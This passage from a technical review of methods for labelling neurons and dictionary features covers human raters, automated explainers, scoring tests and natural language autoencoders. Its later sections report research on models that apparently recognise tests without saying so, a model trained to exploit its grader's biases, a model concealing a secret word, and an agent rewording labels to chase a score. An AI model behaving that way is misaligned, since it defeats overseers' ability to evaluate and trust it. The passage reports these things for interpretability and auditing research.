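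A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because the unit is active on only 0.5% of the area. If a concept covers 12.5% of the area, a unit that is active only on that concept can score at most 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04. Very common concepts are therefore almost impossible to assign. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold altered the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

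The team also checked whether single units were the right things to label. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with 256 random mixtures of those units that carried exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts the method could match fell by 80%. In this network at least, the neurons matched human concepts far better than arbitrary directions did, which fits the case Cammarata and others made for neurons in 2026.

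### What raters thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels against phrases that people had written for the same units of AlexNet. For an earlier study, three people had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most, written a short phrase, and rated their confidence in it. The team used the most common phrase, or the one with the highest confidence rating if all three differed, and kept only the units for which other raters accepted this phrase. Raters then saw 15 top patches with either the human or the automatic label, without knowing which it was, and voted on whether it described most of the patches.

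| Convolutional layer | Units kept | Yes votes for human labels | Yes votes for automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 (last) | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The comparison favours the human labels in two ways. The team dropped units whose human phrase had failed, including 62 in the last layer, but kept those whose automatic label was poor. The raters also judged both labels on top-activating patches, which the human labellers had used, whereas the program had used every labelled image in Broden. The 20-point gap in the last layer is therefore probably an overestimate.

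*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, breaks the votes down by type of concept. In the first layer, raters accepted 92% of human labels for units that respond to colours but only 68% for units that respond to textures. They accepted 44% and 26% of the automatic labels, respectively. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on the shapes and textures of the lower layers. Many patterns of fine lines have no everyday name, unlike most objects.

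That can't be the whole explanation, because people could evidently name these textures. In the last layer, raters accepted 96% of human labels for texture units but only 39% of automatic ones. Broden had just 47 texture concepts, compared with 584 object classes. Its texture labels also cover whole images, so the program couldn't check whether a unit was active on the textured part.

Sometimes the program's label and the human label both fit a unit's top patches. The program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where they had written "windows". Only further tests, such as showing the network horizontal lines that aren't on a road, could decide between the labels.

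A fixed list of concepts also works less well for newer networks. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared labelling methods by how well a neuron's activation correlates with the presence of the labelled concept, as judged by an image model. In a late layer of the classifier ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12, and the best method that uses a single concept reached 0.24. In a newer type of network, the figures were 0.03 and 0.30. Oikarinen and colleagues think Network Dissection scored lower because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species, which are often needed to describe later neurons in these networks.

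### A rubric for whole units

Network Dissection measures how well a unit fits a known concept. When Bricken and colleagues wanted to know whether dictionary features made more sense to people than neurons did, they had no list of concepts to use, so they wrote a rubric. The annotator first forms an interpretation from the unit's activations and the words it promotes, then gives points for:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
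- how well the most strongly activating words fit it (0–5)
- how well the promoted words fit it (0–3)
- whether any promoted words that don't fit have clearly weaker effects than those that do (0–1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

The maximum is 14 instead of 15 because the single point is available only when some promoted words don't fit, and in that case the item before it can't receive full marks.

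One of the paper's authors did the scoring, without knowing which units were neurons and which were dictionary features. To avoid relying on top examples, the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals. The annotator separately scored 412 of these intervals, from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The median interval of a dictionary feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones.

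This is a large difference, but it comes from one person and a model with only 512 neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, paid crowdworkers rated the interpretability of units in other models from 0 to 100, and the gap was smaller. Neurons in a circuit for subject-verb agreement averaged 30, and dictionary features in the equivalent circuit averaged 62. Randomly chosen dictionary features averaged 53, so the crowdworkers found the typical feature only moderately interpretable.

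A score of 0 also shows only that a person failed to find a meaning with the evidence available. The rubric doesn't call for test prompts or interventions. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, a 2026 paper on labelling agents, suggests that features may seem uninterpretable because most studies ask for an explanation in a single attempt, with no chance to experiment. For example, Cammarata arrived at "V shapes" as an explanation of the cat and car neuron in Inception v1 only after years of improvements in method.

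### Whether two people write the same label

If a label is a finding about the network, a second person should be able to reproduce it. The largest collection of human labels suggests that people seldom choose the same words. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers eight cents per description to say what the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit had in common. Each description took about 30 seconds. Three people described each of 20,000 units from seven image networks. The researchers compared the descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close two sentences are in meaning. Identical sentences score 1. Average agreement was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network.

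Some differences between labels are harmless. For one unit, the three labels were "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another, they were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". This second difference matters because the first label makes the unit look polysemantic, while the third gives it a single meaning. A count of polysemantic units that relies on quick human labels will therefore partly reflect how abstractly the labellers wrote.

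People agree much better when they don't have to write anything. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people five short texts, four of which activated a dictionary feature, and asked them to pick the one that didn't. On 56 features of a small language model, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the four texts came from the feature's strongest activations. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, although each person saw only three to five questions per feature. The people were the researchers themselves, so these figures may be higher than outsiders would achieve. Even so, labellers may recognise the same pattern but describe it differently.

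Agreement also falls when the question becomes more theoretical. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators assessed interpretations of 40 features. Each interpretation described what activates the feature and what the feature does to the output. The annotators agreed on 37 of the 40 when judging whether the interpretation was plausible, but on only 28 when judging whether the input and output descriptions were equivalent, shifted or broken apart. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 for the first question and 0.58 for the second.

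People make mistakes even in simple judgements. When Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether images contained clear concepts such as a lizard, about 13% of the answers were wrong. This error rate makes tests of rare concepts unreliable. If 10 images in 10,000 contain a lizard, such a rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. Requiring two independent raters to agree would reduce the wrong marks to about 170, still far more than the number of lizard images. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with an image model's initial estimate of how likely the concept was to be present, and showed raters mainly the images that would affect the result most. These changes reduced the cost of testing one label from about $600 to $0.72.

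### Experts against machines

The results of comparisons between human and machine labels have reversed within a few years. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that even GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that explanations by people and language models were similar. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, the machine labels were much better than the human ones.

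One study obtained three labels for each of 27 dictionary features from a late layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The first came from Delphi, EleutherAI's automated pipeline, in which a language model summarises examples that activate the feature. The second came from an agent, a language model that could also write test sentences and intervene on the feature. The third came from human experts in mechanistic interpretability, who used the prompt-testing and intervention tools of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features.

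Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then used each label to predict which passages would activate the feature (for the detection score) and whether highlighted words were the ones that activated it (for the fuzzing score). An embedding score measured whether the label was closer in meaning to activating passages than to others.

| Labeller | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
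| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary reports scores of 58% for people, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. These figures overstate the gap, because the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages. People scored about 68% on the same average, and they nearly matched the agent and Delphi on the embedding score. Still, the human label had the best average for only one of the 27 features.

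The simplest explanation is that people are now worse than models at this task. A model can compare dozens of examples without getting tired, and experts may read too much into a few odd ones. One human label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, did worse than chance on both detection and fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne say it was accurate when they tested it by hand, but they had also set the criteria for the human labels, so they were not neutral judges.

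The other explanation is that the scores favor the kind of label that machines write. One feature responds mainly to "so far". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Anyone who applied the longer label correctly would still accept every passage containing "so far", so the label probably lost most of those points because the judge model had difficulty with a complicated sentence. For another feature, the expert wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications. This label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input, because detection tests only whether a label describes what activates a feature, not what the feature does.

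Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the quality of the dictionary limits the scores, since many features have no clean description. That would explain why the agent didn't beat Delphi, but not why people did so much worse than both. The gap was even wider on the five features that respond mostly to a single token, where people averaged 70% and the agent 92%. These features are the easiest to label, and experts with a full set of tools are unlikely to have misunderstood them so badly.

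There is separate evidence that such scores can mislead. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for another model. In the activating examples, the feature's strongest token was always the ninth of 17. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was highlighted beat the language models that had done the scoring. This makes fuzzing a less reliable measure, but a shortcut that works for every label can't explain why human labels in particular scored low.

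The experiment had no human judges, who could have settled much of this by applying all three sets of labels to the same passages. The agent provides the best evidence for the second explanation. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more and more like Delphi's. On one feature, it stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times to gain two percentage points. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label did better than both the agent and Delphi.

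## Labels written by language models

Delphi follows an approach that OpenAI introduced in May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One model reads examples and writes a label, a second predicts activations from the label alone, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. Most later methods keep the first step but give the labelling model better evidence or more attempts. The newest methods have a model read the network's internal vectors instead of examples.

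### Explaining and simulating

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the first step, in which the explainer receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. The simulator then receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

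Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Toronto" and weakly to "Montreal". Three possible labels would lead to these predictions on the same five tokens:

| | flights | from | Toronto | to | Montreal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "Toronto" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "Canadian cities" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.79 |
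| Predicted from "travel" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.53 |

The label "Toronto" gets the best score although it leaves out Montreal, because the strongest activations have the most influence on a correlation. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the correlation, so predicting 1 in place of every 10 would give the same scores.

Just over 1,000 of the GPT-2 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues say that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them. Scores fell when the team applied the method to larger networks. A low score can mean that the label is bad, that the simulator misapplied a good label, or that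 no short label fits the neuron.

The team named several other limits. A neuron may represent a concept for which people have no word. The labels also describe only what activates a neuron, not what effect it has. A neuron that activates on full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help to count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. A label also describes a correlation in the sampled text, so even one with a high score could fail on other kinds of text.

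### Labels from what a feature does

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) addressed the lack of information about a feature's effect on output. They gave the explainer model the tokens that a feature makes more likely, which they found either by amplifying the feature or by multiplying its direction by the model's output weights. These descriptions captured the feature's effect on the output better than descriptions based on activating text. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best for predicting both what activates a feature and how it affects the output.

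Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret a dictionary feature from its weights, without an explainer or text. Multiplying the feature's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens activate it, and its decoder direction shows which tokens it promotes. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the promoted tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another, they include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so the obvious label, "trust", would omit that the feature also promotes words with the opposite meaning.

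Many features have no coherent list of top tokens. Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B meet these criteria. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the cut-offs for the output lists.

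Which evidence is useful to a labeller depends on the feature's layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers have a coherent list of promoted tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. The lists of input tokens are coherent only in the first third of the network. A labeller who used only outputs could therefore say little about the early features. The two lists are much more alike in Gemma 2, which uses the same weights to read input tokens and to score output tokens.

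To check that the lists describe real effects, Liu and Deng removed semantic features one at a time, each on the prompt that activated it most. They compared the resulting change in the score of the feature's top token with the change from removing a non-semantic feature of matching size. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones. This is good evidence for the token lists, but the experiment didn't test whether they are better than one-shot labels.

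The features that fail the test may still have a specific effect. A feature can change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to it, without promoting any particular word. Neither a list of tokens nor a summary of activating text can describe such an effect.

### Near misses and labelling agents

Better examples can also improve labels. If all the passages given to an explainer contain "so far", they don't show whether "thus far" would activate the feature too. Contrastive prompts add passages that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, and the explainer has to write a label that separates the two groups.

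SAGE (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that proposes several explanations for a dictionary feature, writes its own passages to test them against each other, and revises them based on the feature's activations. Han and colleagues report that its explanations predict activations more accurately than those of existing methods.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system, InterpAgent. For each candidate label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not, and runs all 24 through the network. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, including the detection score, a language model's rating of the label's coherence, and the statistical gap between activations on the two sets of prompts. The agent then examines where the label did worst and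 proposes a revision. If labels with quite different meanings do equally well, it reports the feature as polysemantic and keeps all of them.

To measure the gain, the researchers had the same language model write a one-shot label from top-activating examples and then revise it up to four times. They recorded which version ranked first.

| Labelling model | Features | One-shot label first | A revised label first |
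|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These figures come from a comparison that favours the revisions, because after four revisions the one-shot label is compared with four others. If all five were equally good, the one-shot label would come first 20% of the time, which is about what happened with Gemini and Claude. GPT-4o mini's one-shot labels came first far more often. Some runs stopped early and produced fewer revisions, so the exact chance level is uncertain. The win rates show that making several attempts and keeping the best one often helps, as Parkhamchuk and Payne found with their simple script. They do not show that a typical revision is better than the original, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando read them as a consistent improvement.

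Individual cases are more persuasive. The one-shot label for one feature of a Gemma 2 model described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was informal French. For another feature, revision made the label worse. The candidates included "coding snippets and equations", terms from medical research, and a combination of pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms. The agent flagged this feature as polysemantic, which is more useful than any of the labels. Agents therefore seem most helpful when the first label misses a condition that a few well-chosen prompts would reveal.

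InterpAgent can also search for features to label. When a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, it finds candidates by comparing activations on Spanish prompts with those on other prompts, then has a language model screen them. Only 0.2–4.0% of candidates pass. This method avoids labelling a whole dictionary, but it finds only features related to topics that users ask about.

### Training a model to read a dictionary direction

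Agents need many runs of the network for each feature, and even one-shot labelling requires collecting new examples for every new dictionary. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a language model to turn a feature's direction into a label.

The model receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, the researchers add the feature's direction to the model's representation of several tokens in the prompt:

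h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the original representation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the representations at those positions, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The later layers process the result and produce the label. Training adjusts those layers but not the earlier ones, so that the direction keeps its meaning.

The training labels come from Neuronpedia, where language models wrote them from top-activating examples. Meng and colleagues had another model filter out the vague and poorly supported ones. They then measured how often the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on features outside the training set, again using a model as the judge. The best results came from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, using a dictionary from its layer 16. The column for early items covers features near the start of the dictionary, which the dictionary's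 training prioritizes.

| Training labels | Ordinary features | Strictly filtered features | Strictly filtered early items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Gemma can hardly do this task without training, but much of its improvement comes from the first 1,500 examples. The trained verbalizer also worked on a smaller dictionary for the same layer without further training. Smaller models did much worse, and a verbalizer for a late layer of the 1-billion-parameter model agreed with Neuronpedia on only about 5% of ordinary features. A simple linear map from one model's activations to another's let the large verbalizer label features of smaller models. The resulting labels were slightly better than those from the smallest model's own verbalizer but worse than those from the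 4-billion-parameter model's.

Meng and colleagues argue that their labels are less superficial than ordinary ones because they come from the direction itself. However, the verbalizer learned to write by imitating labels based on examples. If an explainer tends to label features that respond only to drug names as "medical terms", the verbalizer is likely to learn to do the same. Meng and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, and that errors in the training labels may carry over.

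Scoring labels by agreement may also penalise better ones. Neuronpedia's label for one feature is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer's is "forever". The feature consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever", so the shorter label fits the evidence better. When the researchers added the directions for love and coffee together, the verbalizer produced the label "love of coffee". This would be hard to explain if the verbalizer had only memorised a label for each region of the space, though the researchers chose this example for display.

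### Replacing the dictionary with sentences

The methods above all start with a list of neurons or dictionary items. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that instead takes a whole activation, the residual stream at one token, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. Anthropic released the NLA in May 2026.

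An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the network under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one being studied, reads the explanation and produces an activation. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training lowers the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

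which is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder with a piece of English in the middle.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since each text comes with the activation it should produce. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because it chooses separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly to bring the reconstruction closer. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write those from which the reconstructor came closest to the original activation.

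This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They instructed Claude to describe what a language model would be using to predict the next words. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from these summaries.

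The team reports quality as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone reaches 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6–0.8. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries reach a similar figure, so English appears to carry about as much information about an activation as those dictionaries do, although the models and layers were different.

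An NLA needs no fixed list of features because it can combine words as needed. If a dictionary has no feature for a particular London borough, it has to express an activation about that borough through broader features, but a verbalizer can write the borough's name. A verbalizer can also state a relation, such as a plan to end a line with a particular rhyme, where a dictionary would give only a set of active features. Researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size or write labels afterwards.

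An NLA explanation describes one token in one passage, whereas a feature label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is a claim about every input that activates the feature. The label can be tested once and then reused, but each new token needs its own NLA explanation, which takes about 500 tokens to generate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

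### What the evaluations on Claude models found

The team tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks where they knew some of the information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks are better for comparing NLAs with each other than for showing that NLAs are needed.

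The case studies provide stronger evidence because the team checked them by other means. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The NLA explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

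In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

The most consequential use is detecting when a model represents a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers took explanations from 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts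 more realistic. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. However, the measure isn't calibrated. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly stated it.

NLAs also helped an auditing agent investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it. With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, while a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. But the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the fictional study that described those biases. When its explanations mentioned the study, that information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights.

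### Using a verbalizer on dictionary features

NLAs can apparently help to label a dictionary, though they don't need one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B dictionary directions instead of activations. It gave passable explanations for some features, and these explanations sometimes matched both the top-activating texts and the existing labels. Lin and Chanin call the experiment very unscientific and say they don't know why it works.

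The result is surprising because the verbalizer was trained only on complete activations, which contain far more than one feature. Some related evidence suggests that verbalizers can also describe other kinds of vectors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of an original model from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. For most of the models they tested, the verbalizer's description of the difference revealed the word.

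Lin and Chanin also tried the reverse, giving existing labels to the reconstructor and comparing its output with the feature's direction. The match was almost always very poor. This may be weak evidence about the labels, because the reconstructor produces whole activations. If an activation is the sum of 100 equally strong features at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity with any one of them is only 0.1, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Lin and Chanin got better results by having the verbalizer describe the feature and measuring how similar the description and label were in meaning. This method compares one machine-written text with another, much like the agreement score for SAEVerbalizer.

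### Invented detail

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced a false statement that the text mentioned a particular set of royal annals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims in explanations and check them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the passage. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens. The team therefore reads explanations for recurring themes and gives little weight to single details.

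They next deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but among the false claims, deleting related ones worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both effects were noisy, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any individual claim.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly produce false claims, though they would have expected it to remove some. They acknowledge that the verbalizer, being a full language model, could infer things that aren't in the activation, and that the warm-start summaries introduce unknown biases.

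The deletion results suggest another reason the errors persist. Naming a specific Korean king conveys Korea, royalty and a historical period in a few words. If the name helps the reconstructor get closer to the right activation, training rewards it even when the king does not appear in the text.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) turn this weakness into a general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that what the text says about the activation is true.

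In their example, an explanation links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The apologetic words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the state. If the added claim, which describes the state's role, has no effect on the reconstruction, it could be false without lowering the score. If it moves the reconstruction closer to the target, it raises the score, but a false claim with the same effect would raise it equally.

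The deletion experiment fits this argument. Šekrst and Geld reason that if the score measured truth, false claims would lower it by the same amount whether or not they were related to the subject, but the related ones turned out to be useful. The experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it, which matter most to an auditor.

Earlier work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar pair of models, supports the same conclusion. The pair's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but simple linear classifiers classified the same activations better than the verbalizer did. Chalnev concluded that the high retrieval rate mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

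The paper that introduced NLAs anticipates part of the objection. It recommends treating explanations as hypotheses and testing them with other methods, as the team did for the rhyme and the Russian answers. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this caution and direct some of their criticism at the public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Their main reply is that independent tests are hardest to find where auditors most need them. When auditors suspect a production model of hiding an objective, they have no record of its real one. In the experiments on awareness of testing, some internal state clearly changed with the realism of the prompts. That state could be a belief about being tested, but it could also represent the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark.

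The objection is convincing about the reconstruction score, but it is weaker against findings that have other support. The faulty training data existed regardless of what the verbalizer wrote about it. Also, when the team edited an explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, Opus 4.6 began to give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words had an effect. They argue that the experiment connects the state to the choice without showing whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers. The distinction may not matter for predicting the model's answers, but it does matter for finding out whether the model is trying to please a grader.

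*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) bears on the dispute, although it doesn't cite the objection. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Mossing also co-wrote the original NLA paper and OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons. In one result that favours NLAs, Qwen was usually better at guessing the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer from NLA explanations than from the text itself. The researchers knew the correct answers independently, so the explanations must have contained true information that Qwen did not report when asked directly.

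Other results support the objection. Explanations of how Qwen solved mathematics problems, and of the period of a book, improved early in training and then got worse, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops information useful to a reader when other information improves the reconstruction more. After early training, NLAs also made little progress at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and the researchers think a single activation may contain little information about that.

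They also tried to reduce invented detail directly by having a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. This substantially improved accuracy, with no clear loss on most other tests. When they used the same kind of reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. The reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the passage or its likely continuations. The judge is instructed neither to reward nor to penalise claims about the model's inner state, so this training does not correct the part of an explanation that worries Šekrst and Geld.

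Another proposal, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), is to compare the score from the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer with the score from an independent one. This could reveal a private code that only the original reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. But even with an independent reconstructor, a false clause would still raise the score if it happened to point to the right activation.

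Šekrst and Geld propose separating the claims that identify an activation from those that describe its role, and testing each of the second kind. A researcher would edit a claim and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the output didn't change, the score would not support the claim, and the researcher would mark it as unverified. If it did change, the researcher would add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation and see whether the model behaved as the edited claim predicts. The original team tested the rabbit rhyme this way. A failed test would be hard to interpret, because even that edit worked only about half the time, although it concerned a plan that researchers had already found in an earlier Claude model.

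## How a label is tested

Researchers test a label by using it to predict something about the feature and checking the prediction against the network. Suppose a feature is labeled "Colorado". The label is too narrow if the feature is also active on text about Utah, and too broad if the feature is inactive on much of the text about Colorado. The common tests detect labels that are too narrow much more reliably than labels that are too broad, and most of them don't measure the feature's effect on the model.

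### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced detection and fuzzing in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* as alternatives to the simulation score that need less compute, and released them as part of Delphi. They reasoned that because a dictionary feature is inactive on almost all text, a label should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, and predicting the exact strength of the activation matters less.

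In detection, a judge model receives the label and a few short passages, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. The team used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random passages on which it was inactive. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. Fuzzing uses similar passages with some tokens marked, and the judge predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

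On a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. Scoring 100,000 features with an open Llama model would cost about $600 to $700 with either test, and $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation. People also rated 81 labels against about 700 passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

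The two tests miss different errors. Detection doesn't check which word activates the feature, so a label can score well even if it names the right topic but the wrong word. Fuzzing can miss errors about context. One label began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The feature was active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". When "is" was marked, the judge could recognize it as a linking verb. But most passages contain a linking verb, so the label didn't help the judge find the passages that activate the feature.

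Fuzzing is also easy when the wrong marks are obviously wrong. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text, while the simulator had to predict which part of the address would activate the feature.

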